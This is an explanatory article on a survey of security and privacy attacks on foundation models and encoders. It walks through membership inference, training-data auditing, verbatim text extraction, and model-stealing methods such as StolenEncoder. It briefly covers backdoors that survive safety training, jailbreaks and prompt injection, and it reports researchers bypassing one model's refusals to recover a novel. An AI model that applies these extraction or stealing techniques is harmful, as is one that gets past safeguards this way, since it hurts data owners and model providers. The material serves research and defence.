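# The survey of ten security and privacy problems in foundation models by Jia, Liu and Gong

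## What the survey covers and how it frames the problem

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that its developer trains once on a very large dataset and that others reuse for many tasks. Examples include GPT, which produces text, and CLIP, which relates images to captions. Research on the security and privacy of these models covers how an adversary can recover private training data, copy a model without paying for its development, plant a hidden fault in it, or run up its operator's computing bill.

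In *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, Jinyuan Jia, Hongbin Liu and Neil Zhenqiang Gong (2023) sorted these threats into ten problems and described what researchers knew and did not yet know about each. All three worked at Duke University when they wrote the survey, which is twenty-one pages long in print.

Jia, Liu and Gong first posted the survey in autumn 2021 as *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Self-Supervised Learning* and gave it the present title in June 2023. Springer published it that December as a chapter of *AI Embedded Assurance for Cyber Systems*, edited by Cliff Wang, S. S. Iyengar and Kun Sun. The main change between the November 2021 and June 2023 versions is that "foundation models" largely replaced "self-supervised learning", which means training on unlabelled data with a training signal taken from the data itself. In 2021 they called self-supervised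 learning a promising approach to general-purpose AI, and in 2023 they wrote the same of foundation models. The list of ten problems stayed the same and the open questions hardly changed, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two versions.

The chapter's descriptions of topics as "unexplored" therefore apply to 2021. The newest works cited in the 2021 text include preprints from August of that year.

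### Encoders, feature vectors and downstream classifiers

The models in the chapter are encoders, which are networks that turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a feature vector. This vector is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or a few thousand, that represents the input. A good encoder gives similar vectors to inputs with similar content. Pre-training is the first, expensive round of training that produces the encoder.

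Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts X-rays. Its developers run a modest number of labelled X-rays through a ready-made encoder and train a small classifier, called a downstream classifier, on the resulting vectors. The classifier needs few labels because the encoder already extracts useful features from the images. The developers may leave the encoder unchanged or fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters on their own data.

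An encoder can learn without labels through contrastive learning. The best-known version for images is SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020. The training program takes a batch of *N* images and makes two augmented copies of each, that is, randomly altered versions, perhaps one cropped and one recoloured. It then adjusts the encoder so that two copies of one image get similar vectors and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. For a copy *i* whose partner is *j*, the quantity to minimise is

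$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *z* is the vector for a copy. SimCLR passes the feature vector through a small extra network before the comparison and discards that network after training. Sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum in the denominator runs over every copy in the batch except *i*.

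A batch of two images, a dog and a lorry, gives four copies. The first dog copy has one partner, the other dog copy, and two negatives, the lorry copies. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the similarity to each negative is 0.1, so each negative contributes exp(0.2), about 1.22. If the two dog copies have similarity 0.9, the partner contributes exp(1.8), about 6.05. The partner's fraction of the total is then 6.05/8.49, or 0.71, and the loss is about 0.34. If their similarity is 0.5, the partner contributes 2.72, the fraction falls to 0.53 and the loss rises to about 0.64. Training pushes the encoder from the second case towards the first. The negatives penalise an encoder that returns the same vector for every input. Such an encoder would match every partner perfectly, but its loss here would be log 3, about 1.10, which is worse than in either case above.

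The formula uses no labels, and the training directly rewards the encoder for treating copies of its own training images alike, both of which matter to attackers.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the same idea to images and text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it is trained to match each image with its own caption, using the other captions in the batch as negatives. Both encoders map their inputs into the same vector space, so a user can classify a picture without labelled examples by encoding "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a lorry" and checking which vector is closer to the picture's.

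### The "operating system" argument

Jia, Liu and Gong compare a pre-trained foundation model to the "operating system" of the AI ecosystem and conclude that a security or privacy flaw in it is a single point of failure. Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li (2021) had made the same comparison about two months earlier, in the security section of Stanford's report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They also used the phrase "single point of failure" and covered much the same attacks. Jia, Liu and Gong cite the Stanford report only in a general string of references.

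Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Pre-training takes so much data and computing that few organisations do it.
2. Many products therefore run on the same encoder.
3. A product that runs on an encoder inherits the encoder's faults.
4. The people who build the product cannot easily find or repair those faults.

The third premise is the best supported, and part of it can be shown without an experiment. If developers leave the encoder *f* unchanged and train a classifier *g* on top, the product's answer to an input *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). If an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign until the encoder gives it the same vector as a picture of a speed-limit sign, every possible *g* will give the two pictures the same answer, because *g* receives only the vector. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of CLIP, which classified an apple with the word "iPod" stuck to it as an iPod.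 They point out that a face-recognition system built on CLIP would still be sensitive to writing, so a person might evade it by wearing printed text.

The proof no longer holds after fine-tuning, because *f* itself changes, so inheritance has to be tested empirically. There is some evidence for it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST. It cites work in which backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular pattern in the input switches on) survived a downstream user's fine-tuning, and other work in which they survived additional safety training.

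The second premise is plausible, but nobody cited here has measured it. Vassilev and colleagues say that in generative AI "a smaller number of foundation models" commonly supports a wide range of applications, and they warn that a flaw in one model could spread to many of them. They don't give figures for how many products share a model. They also note that systems that predict or classify, rather than generate content, still dominate industrial use, and how many of those rely on a shared encoder is a separate question. Developers choose among several competing models, and a fault in one reaches only the products that use it. "Single" is therefore too strong for the ecosystem as a whole, though it may be exact for the customers of one provider.

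The analogy with an operating system is weakest on the fourth premise. The maker of an operating system can send out a patch, but in 2021 the Stanford report still listed "model patching" as an open problem, and a developer who has downloaded a faulty encoder keeps it until somebody replaces it. However, a provider that runs the model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers at once.

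The chapter's framing omits the other half of the Stanford argument. Tramèr and colleagues observe that applications can inherit protections as well as vulnerabilities, so a shared model can serve as a security "choke point". A model that resists adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead it, can keep that resistance when a developer adapts it to a new task. A model that many applications share is a prime target, but its maker can usually spend far more on defence than the maker of any single application. Jia, Liu and Gong report that classifiers are much more robust when their encoder was pre-trained to resist adversarial examples, but they don't use this result to qualify their argument about a single point of failure. That argument is a good reason to study encoders closely, but it does not establish that sharing encoders is less secure than having every developer train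 and defend a separate model.

### Three aims and ten problems

Jia, Liu and Gong sort the threats using the three classical aims of information security. Confidentiality means nobody accesses information without authorisation. Integrity means nobody alters data or a system's behaviour without authorisation. Availability means the intended users can use the system when they need it.

Six of the ten problems concern the confidentiality of the data or the model, since a company may regard a model's architecture and parameters as trade secrets. Three concern integrity, and the authors distinguish them by when the attacker acts. A poisoning attack tampers only with training, an evasion attack tampers only with inputs to the finished model (the "testing" phase), and a backdoor attack requires both. The last one concerns availability. The table lists the ten in the authors' order. Some entries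 mention graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, such as a set of friendships; encoders exist for these as well as for images and text.

| Aim | Problem | Target | Stage | Question left open in the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Data tracing and auditing | Data that a developer may have used without permission | After training; owners may also mark their data beforehand | How can an audit come with a formal statistical guarantee? |
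| Confidentiality | Membership inference | The fact that an item was in the pre-training data | After training | What protects an encoder, given that defences made for classifiers fall short? |
| Confidentiality | Reconstruction | The content of the pre-training data | After training | Can an attacker recover images or graph links from an encoder? |
| Confidentiality | Attribute and property inference | A sensitive trait of one person, or a property of the whole training set | After training | How far do these attacks reach with encoders, and would noise in the feature vectors stop them? |
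| Confidentiality | Hyperparameter stealing | Settings the developer chose, such as the architecture and the kinds of augmentation | After training | How could an attacker infer them, and how could the owner hide them? |
| Confidentiality | Parameter stealing | The encoder's learned parameters, or a close imitation of the encoder | After training | Which attacks and defences work for encoders? |
| Integrity | Backdoor attacks | Answers to inputs that carry the attacker's trigger | Training and testing | Do backdoors work in graph encoders, and how can a user detect and erase one? |
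| Integrity | Poisoning attacks | Answers to a few chosen inputs, or to inputs in general | Training | Can poisoned pre-training data ruin the accuracy of downstream classifiers, and do known defences carry over? |
| Integrity | Evasion attacks | The answer to a slightly altered input | Testing | Can an encoder be provably robust, and make the classifiers on top of it provably robust? |
| Availability | Resource depletion | Computing time and energy | Training or testing | Can an attacker slow an encoder's pre-training or its use? |

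Some of the problems don't fit neatly under the survey's security aims. Data tracing is hardly an attack, since it is done by someone whose photographs or writings may have gone into a model and who wants to know whether the developer used them. Membership inference also tests whether a given item was in the training data, but the person testing is an attacker. Jia, Liu and Gong note that one can be used for the other, though without formal guarantees. They place poisoning that spoils a model's answers in general under integrity, but concede that it could equally count against availability, since nobody will use an encoder that does not work. Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning under both. They also call the class "privacy" rather than "confidentiality", and they have one entry, model extraction, for theft of either architecture or parameters, where the chapter separates hyperparameters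 from parameters.

The last row of the table, on resource depletion, is partly an inference. Jia, Liu and Gong state that an attacker could mount this attack on an encoder, but the demonstrations they cite are on classifiers.

### How the research agenda works

In most of the ten entries, the authors start with an attack that researchers have demonstrated on classifiers, ask whether it also works on encoders, and look for something specific to encoders that would change the answer. Under parameter stealing, for example, they cite attacks on classifiers going back to 2005, state that nobody had studied the theft of encoders trained by self-supervision, and say the key challenge is how to exploit the "unique characteristics" of that training.

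Jia, Liu and Gong say little about what those characteristics are, but their examples show some of them. A standard way to put a backdoor in a classifier, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017 as BadNets, is to stamp a pattern on some training images and change their labels to the one the attacker wants. An encoder's pre-training data need not have any labels to change. Early membership attacks on classifiers read the confidence score for each possible label, but an encoder returns only a vector. Several familiar attacks therefore lose something they depend on, but attackers also gain new openings. Developers often collect pre-training data from the open internet, where anyone can post, and the contrastive loss leaves a measurable trace in how similar the encoder's vectors are for two copies of one image.

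The agenda is useful because each question is concrete enough for a research group to settle by building the attack and measuring it. Jia, Liu and Gong had done this twice by August 2021, with a membership attack and a backdoor attack on image encoders. The agenda also largely extends their earlier work. Gong had co-authored a method for stealing the hyperparameters of classifiers in 2018 and, with Jia, defences against attribute inference and membership inference in 2018 and 2019. A list drawn up this way will tend to contain threats similar to those already studied in classifiers. It offers no obvious way to identify threats that arise because a model writes text or follows instructions.

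### Misuse, and the models that do not fit

The survey's most obvious omission is harm by authorised users. In the Stanford report's section on misuse, Antoine Bosselut, Shelby Grossman and Ben Newman define misuse as using a model as its makers intended, such as to generate language, but to hurt people. They distinguish this from security, where bad actors exploit a vulnerability or an unintended ability. One of their examples of misuse is propaganda: people in Russia had paid American freelancers between $75 and $200 an article for a disinformation campaign, and a language model would lower that cost.

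A propagandist with a paid account can misuse a foundation model without violating confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality holds because the propagandist reads only what the account covers. Integrity holds because the model's parameters are unchanged and it produces fluent text on request, as designed. Availability holds because other customers can still use the service. These three aims protect a system, its data and its legitimate users against an attacker, but here the attacker is a legitimate user and the victims may never have used the system.

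The same can happen with an encoder. OpenAI's documentation for CLIP put face recognition and other surveillance outside the model's intended scope, but CLIP had learned rich facial features in training, and Tramèr and colleagues note that a developer can repurpose it for these uses. The result would be an ordinary, technically sound downstream classifier, and none of the ten problems would cover what was wrong with it.

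For predictive systems, the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has only the three classical objectives, with privacy in place of confidentiality. For generative systems it adds a fourth, "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately gets round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. NIST's own summary of the taxonomy also lists misuse attacks only for generative systems. Developers now train many models to refuse harmful requests, and wording a request to get past the refusal, known as a jailbreak, falls under this fourth objective. A jailbreak arguably also meets the taxonomy's definition of an integrity violation in a generative system, which is forcing the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" to suit the attacker, because it makes the model behave against its developer's intentions.

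This fourth class is narrower than misuse in the Stanford sense because it covers only cases where someone defeats a restriction. By this definition, a propagandist who uses a model with no safeguards is not attacking it, and neither is a developer who uses CLIP for surveillance. NIST has filled the part of the gap that resembles a security problem and left the rest to other kinds of policy.

For encoders that feed classifiers, the chapter uses the same three divisions that NIST still used for predictive systems in 2025. But its 2023 title refers to foundation models, a broader category. Jia, Liu and Gong use "foundation model" and "encoder" interchangeably, while *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* defines a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, and gives GPT-3 as an example. The chapter's abstract also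 mentions GPT, but the chapter's worked example for language is BERT, which Google introduced in 2018 and pre-trained by hiding words in a text and having the network fill them in. BERT returns vectors, which are not useful until someone builds a classifier on them, whereas GPT returns text, and a user can adapt it to a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, without any downstream training.

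This difference affects which attacks a survey includes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a later and much broader survey, lists both jailbreaks and backdoors as threats to every type of model it covers. For language models, it adds prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a model processes. Jia, Liu and Gong do discuss a text generator, GPT-2, as a model that attackers can steal training data from or corrupt with a backdoor.

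## Finding out what a model was trained on

Four of the ten problems concern a model's training data. Data auditing and membership inference both test whether a particular item was in the training set. In reconstruction, the attacker does not have the item and tries to recover it from the model. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some things about a person and tries to learn one sensitive fact about them. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of women among the people in it.

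A data owner and an attacker can use the same test for opposite purposes. *10 security and privacy problems in large foundation models* supports auditing on the grounds that European data-protection law entitles people to know how companies use their data, and that the US Federal Trade Commission made the company Ever delete models built on user data it had no permission to use. An owner could also use an audit to check that a company has deleted data when asked. But if several hospitals jointly train an encoder on their scans, one of them could use the test to find out whether a given person's scan came from another hospital.

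The two uses need different standards of proof. A snooper gains from a guess that is right four times in five, but an owner who accuses a company of training on their data has to know how often the test gives a false positive.

### EncoderMI

An encoder gives out no confidence scores for a membership test to read, so Liu and Qu (2021), in *EncoderMI*, working with Jia and Gong, compared the vectors of altered copies of one image instead. An encoder that has overfitted gives more similar vectors to copies of its own training images than to copies of new ones. Their method needs only black-box access, which is the ability to send in images and read the vectors that come back:

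1. The tester gathers 20,000 images, trains a substitute encoder on half of them and keeps the other half out. The tester now has an encoder whose members are known.
2. For each of the 20,000 images, the tester makes ten augmented copies, runs them through the substitute encoder and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. Ten vectors make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. The tester sorts each list of 45 similarities from highest to lowest and trains a small neural network to tell the members' lists from the non-members'.
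4. To test a disputed image, the tester sends ten copies of it to the real encoder and gives the resulting 45 similarities to the network.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, the network correctly identified 88.7% of images as members or non-members when the tester did not know the target encoder's architecture, training algorithm or type of training data, and 96.5% when the tester knew all three. Half of the test images were members, so guessing would score 50%. Liu and Qu also adapted five older methods. Four scored between 47% and 55% across the datasets tried, and the fifth, which compares patches of a single image, scored 65% to 69%.

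These conditions made the tester's job easier. Each target encoder was trained for 1,600 passes over just 10,000 images, and Liu and Qu found that accuracy drops as the training set grows. They therefore also tried the method on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, and got an accuracy between 66% and 75%.

That figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so for "potential members" Liu and Qu used images that Google and Flickr returned for common keywords, and they acknowledge that some may not have been members. To get images that were certainly not members, they joined pairs of other search results side by side. Random crops of a joined image can differ widely, since one may show mostly a beaver and the next mostly a clock. Any encoder would tend to give such crops less similar vectors, whatever its training data. The test may therefore have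 measured the difference between single and joined pictures. Liu and Qu did not measure this effect, which is inferred from the test's design, but the possibility makes the CLIP result weak evidence that the method works on a model of that size.

One defence is early stopping, which trains the encoder for fewer passes so that it overfits less. This made EncoderMI less accurate, but also the classifiers built on the encoder. Liu and Qu suggest two other defences without testing them. One is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single item, and would probably reduce accuracy considerably. The other is to add carefully chosen noise to the feature vectors, which is difficult because the test depends on how ten vectors relate to one another.

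### Whether membership inference counts as evidence

Developers of large models seldom publish their training data, so researchers testing membership attacks have to assemble sets of members and non-members after training. They often compare text that was probably in the training data with text written after the developer stopped collecting data.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well they could separate members from non-members without querying the model. In one widely used dataset, WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. Looking for dates in the text identified 52.3% of members while mislabelling 5% of non-members. At the same error rate, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of members, and the best published attack,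 which did query a model, identified 43.2%.

Tests of this kind beat the published attacks on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues tried. Some margins were tiny, such as 79.9 against 79.6 on a scale where guessing scores 50. But even a tie would undermine the attacks, because a score that anyone can reach without the model is no evidence of what the model retains. Narrowing the time gap did not fully fix the problem. In one dataset, which compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a tag from the template of a conference with a deadline that month.

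The attacks may still work, but these datasets can't be used to show it. The objection applies to EncoderMI's CLIP result but not to its Tiny-ImageNet results, where the members and non-members came from the same collection of photographs.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better datasets would not make membership inference acceptable in court. The data's owner needs to know how likely the test would be to flag their item if the model had been trained without it. Measuring that would mean retraining the model without the item, probably many times, but an outsider does not know the rest of the training set and cannot afford the computing. Testing other items that the developer certainly did not use does not give this probability, because a model can behave unusually on one text even if it behaves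 normally on a thousand others.

Zhang and colleagues object that comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts, though it looks more promising, can mislead because publication changes the rest of the internet. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every line of the books from a model's training data, the model would still assign the Potter version a higher probability than the Osborne version, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia entries are full of the name. A test based on that difference would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the books.

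In their solution, the owner introduces the randomness. An owner draws one of 1,000 meaningless strings at random, hides it in the code of a web page, and later ranks all 1,000 by how predictable they are to the model. If the developer did not train on the page, the draw had no influence on the model, so the published string has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten most predictable. In general, flagging a string that ranks in the top *k* of *M* candidates gives a false-positive rate of at most *k*/*M*. This bound holds for any model and requires no retraining. The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

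*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) adds a problem that would remain even if retraining were free. A text can be absent from a training set while a near-copy is present, such as the same agency story in another newspaper. Testers usually calibrate for the case where nothing similar is present. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on news articles, and set their test to wrongly label 1% of absent articles as members when the data contained no near-copy. When the data did contain a near-copy, the test labelled absent articles as members 99.7% of the time.

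Removing close duplicates and retraining did not help much, because the looser copies that escaped the filter still caused error rates above 90%, even though the test was set to allow only 5%. With paraphrases, the error rate was about 10% at the same setting. The test works unusually well on the fine-tuned models used here, so the exact rates may not carry over to a large model's original training.

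If a test also reacts to copies of a text, how much that matters depends on the claim. A newspaper that objects to any use of its reporting may be content to show that some version of an article was in the training data. But such a test doesn't help a person who wants to know whether a company deleted one specific record.

### An audit with a bounded false-detection rate

In 2021, Jia, Liu and Gong asked for audits with a formal statistical guarantee. Huang, Gong and Reiter provided one in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024), which they posted about two months before Zhang and colleagues' critique. It relies on the same idea of randomness under the owner's control.

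Before posting an image, the owner makes two versions of it by adding a faint pattern to the pixels in one and subtracting the same pattern in the other. No pixel changes by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Within that limit, a program chooses the pattern that makes the two versions as different as possible to an ordinary image-recognition network. The owner then tosses a fair coin to decide which version to publish and keeps the other secret.

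Once a suspect model is available, the owner runs a membership test on both versions of each image and counts how often the published one gets the higher score. For encoders, Huang and colleagues used a score based on EncoderMI. The test need not be accurate, and it may even rate both versions as members. If the developer never used the published images, the coin tosses have no effect on the model, and each published version has a one-half probability of getting the higher score. With 100 images, the probability of this happening 65 or more times is about 0.0018, so an owner who counts 65 has good reason to reject chance as the explanation.

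An owner with thousands of images would rather stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, since each comparison takes many queries and providers charge for them. But checking the tally after every comparison and stopping as soon as it looks significant produces far too many false positives. Huang and colleagues therefore use a sequential test. The owner picks image pairs in random order and, after each one, computes a range for the total number of wins across all *N* pairs. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the ranges contain the true total. The owner declares that the developer used the data once the bottom of the range reaches a threshold *T*.

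A false detection can then happen in only two ways. Either one of the ranges was wrong, which has probability at most α, or the coins really did fall so unevenly that the published versions won *T* times by luck. A standard bound on coin tosses limits the second probability, so the total false-detection rate stays below *p* if the owner chooses *T* such that

$$\left(\frac{e^{\,2T/N-1}}{(2T/N)^{2T/N}}\right)^{N/2} \le p-\alpha$$

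Huang and colleagues set *p* to 5% and α to 2.5%. The formula then gives a threshold of 2,638 wins (just under 53%) for 5,000 images and 40 wins (80%) for 50 images. An owner with few images therefore needs a much stronger signal from each one.

When a tenth of the training images were marked, the audit detected their use in 59 of 60 trials on encoders trained by contrastive learning. It also detected the use of marked data in every trial on CLIP and Meta's language model Llama 2, but Huang and colleagues only fine-tuned these models, using a small dataset with a tenth of it marked. They expect the method to carry over to pre-training, which they could not afford to test. Encoders were harder to audit than classifiers, and on one dataset the audit needed at least twelve times as many images to reach a result.

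To convince a third party, an owner would have to file a cryptographic commitment to both versions before publishing, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing the "secret" version afterwards.

The guarantee covers only false accusations, and the method's weakness is missed cases. In *Anonymity Unveiled*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) ran Huang and colleagues' code on image classifiers. It detected every case when 1% of the training data was marked. At 0.1%, it detected only 20% of cases, or 5% if the model returned labels without scores. For CLIP, 0.1% would be 400,000 captioned images, more than almost any individual owns. The experiment reduced the number and share of marked images together, so it is less clear how well the method would work for a picture agency with a very large number of marked images that still made up a tiny share of the data.

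A developer can also try to defeat the audit. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that every countermeasure that worked on a classifier also seriously reduced its accuracy, although for encoders they described the performance loss from early stopping as modest. Zonghao Huang's dissertation, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (2026), presented AcidWash, a way to purify marked data that makes detection harder while keeping the model useful. A negative audit is therefore poor evidence that a developer did not train on the data.

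If someone reposts a marked image, the repost carries the mark, and a developer who collected only the repost would fail the audit. A positive result therefore shows that the marked image reached the training data by some route, but does not prove that the developer took it from the owner's page. Marking also doesn't help with pictures that people posted before they had heard of it, which includes everything in CLIP's training set. Owners can use this method to find out whether a model was trained on their data only if they plan ahead and have a lot of data.

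### Recovering the text itself

Reconstruction avoids much of the statistical argument, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage word for word by luck. Zhang and colleagues accept it as sound evidence if the prompt is short or unrelated to the passage, and the passage is long and unpredictable. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" could have predicted the sequence without having been trained on it. The chance of a false positive is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is enormous for a few sentences of ordinary prose.

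The chapter's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had it generate a large amount of text and used membership inference to pick out the passages most likely to be memorised. They checked 1,800 of these passages and confirmed that 604 were verbatim training text. Membership inference is useful here even with an unknown error rate, because the passages it picks out are checked separately.

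Later work recovered nearly whole books. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and could regenerate nearly all of it from the opening line of its first chapter. They also found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues published a similar test of commercial models available only through a company's servers. They recovered 76.8% of the same novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they first had to bypass its refusals, and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

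Harry Potter is close to a worst case because so many copies and quotations of it circulate online, so the figures show how much a model can retain of a very popular text rather than a typical one. The GPT-2 work raised the worry that a model might reveal small pieces of private information, but a model that can return most of a novel is a copyright problem as well.

Whether an attacker could do the same to an encoder was an open question in 2021. Jia, Liu and Gong suggested that an attacker could try it on a model like CLIP by encoding the words "A photo of" followed by a person's name, then adjusting an image until its vector is as close as possible to that of the words. If the model had learned that person's face, the image might come to resemble it. They also proposed starting from a blurred or partly hidden picture and recovering the rest.

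### Attributes and properties

Attribute inference can work on people who are not in the training set. In an early example that the chapter cites, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used a model that predicts drug doses to infer patients' genetic markers from their background and stable dose. The attack is simpler with an encoder. The attacker collects feature vectors for people whose sensitive attribute is known, trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the vector, and applies it to other people's vectors. A company that stores or shares vectors instead of photographs because it thinks they are anonymous may therefore be revealing the attribute.

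Property inference targets a model's training set. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues trained a classifier that took another model as input and predicted whether that model's training data had a certain property. Jia, Liu and Gong suggest that a company might use such an attack to learn why a competitor's product is better.

The main evidence on contrastive learning comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning* (2021), by Xinlei He and Yang Zhang. According to the chapter, they found that contrastive models leaked more about attributes and less about membership than models trained on labels. A plausible reason for the greater attribute leakage is that a contrastive encoder has no particular task, so it keeps anything that distinguishes one image from another, while a network trained to sort faces by age can discard whatever does not help with age.

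The lower leakage in the second result may partly reflect the choice of attack. He and Zhang applied existing membership attacks to a classifier built on top of the encoder. Liu and Qu found that attacks of that type did little better than guessing at identifying which data an encoder was trained on, even where comparing vectors directly worked well.

To protect attributes, the chapter proposes adapting AttriGuard, a defence by Jia and Gong that adds carefully chosen noise to the data an attacker sees, so that the attacker's classifier makes mistakes. Noise added to feature vectors would have to hide the attribute while keeping the vectors useful for legitimate purposes. This is much harder when the attribute is related to the task, as age is in medical images.

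## Stealing the model

The other two confidentiality problems concern the model itself, which a company may sell access to while keeping its workings secret. *10 security and privacy problems in large foundation models* separates them by what the attacker tries to steal. In hyperparameter stealing, the attacker tries to infer settings the developer chose, such as the architecture, the batch size or, for an encoder, the kinds of augmentation. In parameter stealing, the attacker tries to obtain the numbers the model learned in training.

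Jia, Liu and Gong give two motives for stealing hyperparameters. Good settings are expensive to find, because a developer may have to train many models to compare them, and knowing the settings can help an attacker steal the parameters.

Parameter stealing has two versions. In the first, the attacker recovers the exact parameters. This is easy for a very simple model, such as one that takes two inputs and returns the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. The attacker sends in (0, 0) to learn *b*, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) to work out *w*₁ and *w*₂. In the second version, the attacker trains a new model, called a surrogate, to give the same answers as the original. The surrogate may have completely different parameters and even a different architecture.

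### StolenEncoder

The June 2023 text of the chapter still states that nobody had studied parameter stealing for self-supervised learning, but Jia, Liu and Gong had already done so. In January 2022 they and Yupei Liu posted *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022), an attack of the second kind. It assumes an attacker who can only send images to the encoder and pay for the feature vectors. They tested the attack on encoders they had trained themselves, two public encoders and one paid service.

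The attacker starts with a modest set of unlabelled images, *D*, and buys the target encoder's vector for each one. The attacker then trains a new encoder to minimise two quantities:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(x)\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x),\, f_s(A(x))\big)$$

Here *f*ₜ is the target encoder, *f*ₛ is the copy, *d* is the distance between two vectors, and *A*(*x*) is a randomly altered version of the image *x*. The first term trains the copy to match the target on the original images. The second trains the copy to produce, for each altered image, the vector that the target produced for the original. Training minimises ℒ₁ + λℒ₂, with λ set to 20 in most of the experiments.

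The second term saves the attacker most of the queries. A small set of images is not enough to train a good copy, so the attacker also needs altered versions of them, and would normally have to query the target for the vector of each altered version in every round of training. But contrastive learning has already trained the target to produce similar vectors for an image and its altered versions, so the attacker can reuse the original image's vector and query the target only once per image.

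In one experiment, the attacker had 2,500 images, and a traffic-sign classifier built on the target encoder was 80.7% accurate. With the first term alone, a classifier built on the copy reached 51.5%. Adding the second term raised this to 79.2%. Querying the target encoder separately for every altered image gave 79.1%, but took 252,500 queries instead of 2,500.

The attacker did not need to know the target's hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues used one fairly large architecture to copy targets with seven different architectures, and the copies were about as accurate as the targets or better. The copying also worked without the same augmentations the target's developer had used. These results weaken the second motive for stealing hyperparameters, at least for an attacker who is content with a surrogate.

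They then copied CLIP, which was already public and so served only as a test case. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original at recognising handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, using 592 graphics processors for 432 hours. Copying it took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor.

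Those four tasks are a weak test of whether the copy captured what makes CLIP valuable. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch on 105,000 images from the same collection. It scored slightly higher than the CLIP copy on digits and traffic signs, clearly higher on clothing, and lower on house numbers. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different image sizes and architectures, but it suggests that an attacker with that many images could have done about as well on three of the tasks without copying CLIP. None of the tasks involved matching pictures to captions, which CLIP was built to do.

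The savings from copying are clearer for an encoder that the company Clarifai sold at $3.20 per 1,000 queries. Training and testing classifiers for the same four tasks through the paid service required vectors for about 291,000 images, which cost $931.60. Copying the encoder took 5,000 queries, which cost $16, and classifiers built on the copy were at least 95% as accurate as those built on the original.

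### Why altering the vectors was not enough

A provider can try to spoil the copy by returning less exact vectors. Liu and colleagues adapted three such defences from work on classifiers. The provider can truncate each vector by setting all but its largest values to zero, round the values, or add a perturbation calculated to mislead the copy's training. The table gives the accuracy of traffic-sign classifiers for one target encoder, whose vectors have 512 values.

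| What the provider returns | Accuracy for a paying customer | Accuracy with the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Only the 10 largest values | 48.7% | 63.4% |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| Vectors with a strong misleading perturbation | 48.3% | 53.4% |

Honest customers receive the same damaged vectors as the thief, and in these cases they suffered more, probably because a customer's classifier depends on those vectors for as long as the customer uses the service. The thief uses them only for training, where errors can partly average out, and the finished copy returns complete vectors.

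One result is more favourable to the defence than the overall verdict of "insufficient". On another encoder, a mild perturbation cut the copy's accuracy from 79.4% to 71.1%, while the customer's accuracy rose slightly. An attacker could have reached 71.4% by training an encoder from scratch on the same 2,500 images, so the theft gained nothing. But the perturbation worked much less well on the other two encoders tested, and Liu and colleagues assumed the provider knew exactly how the attacker would train the copy.

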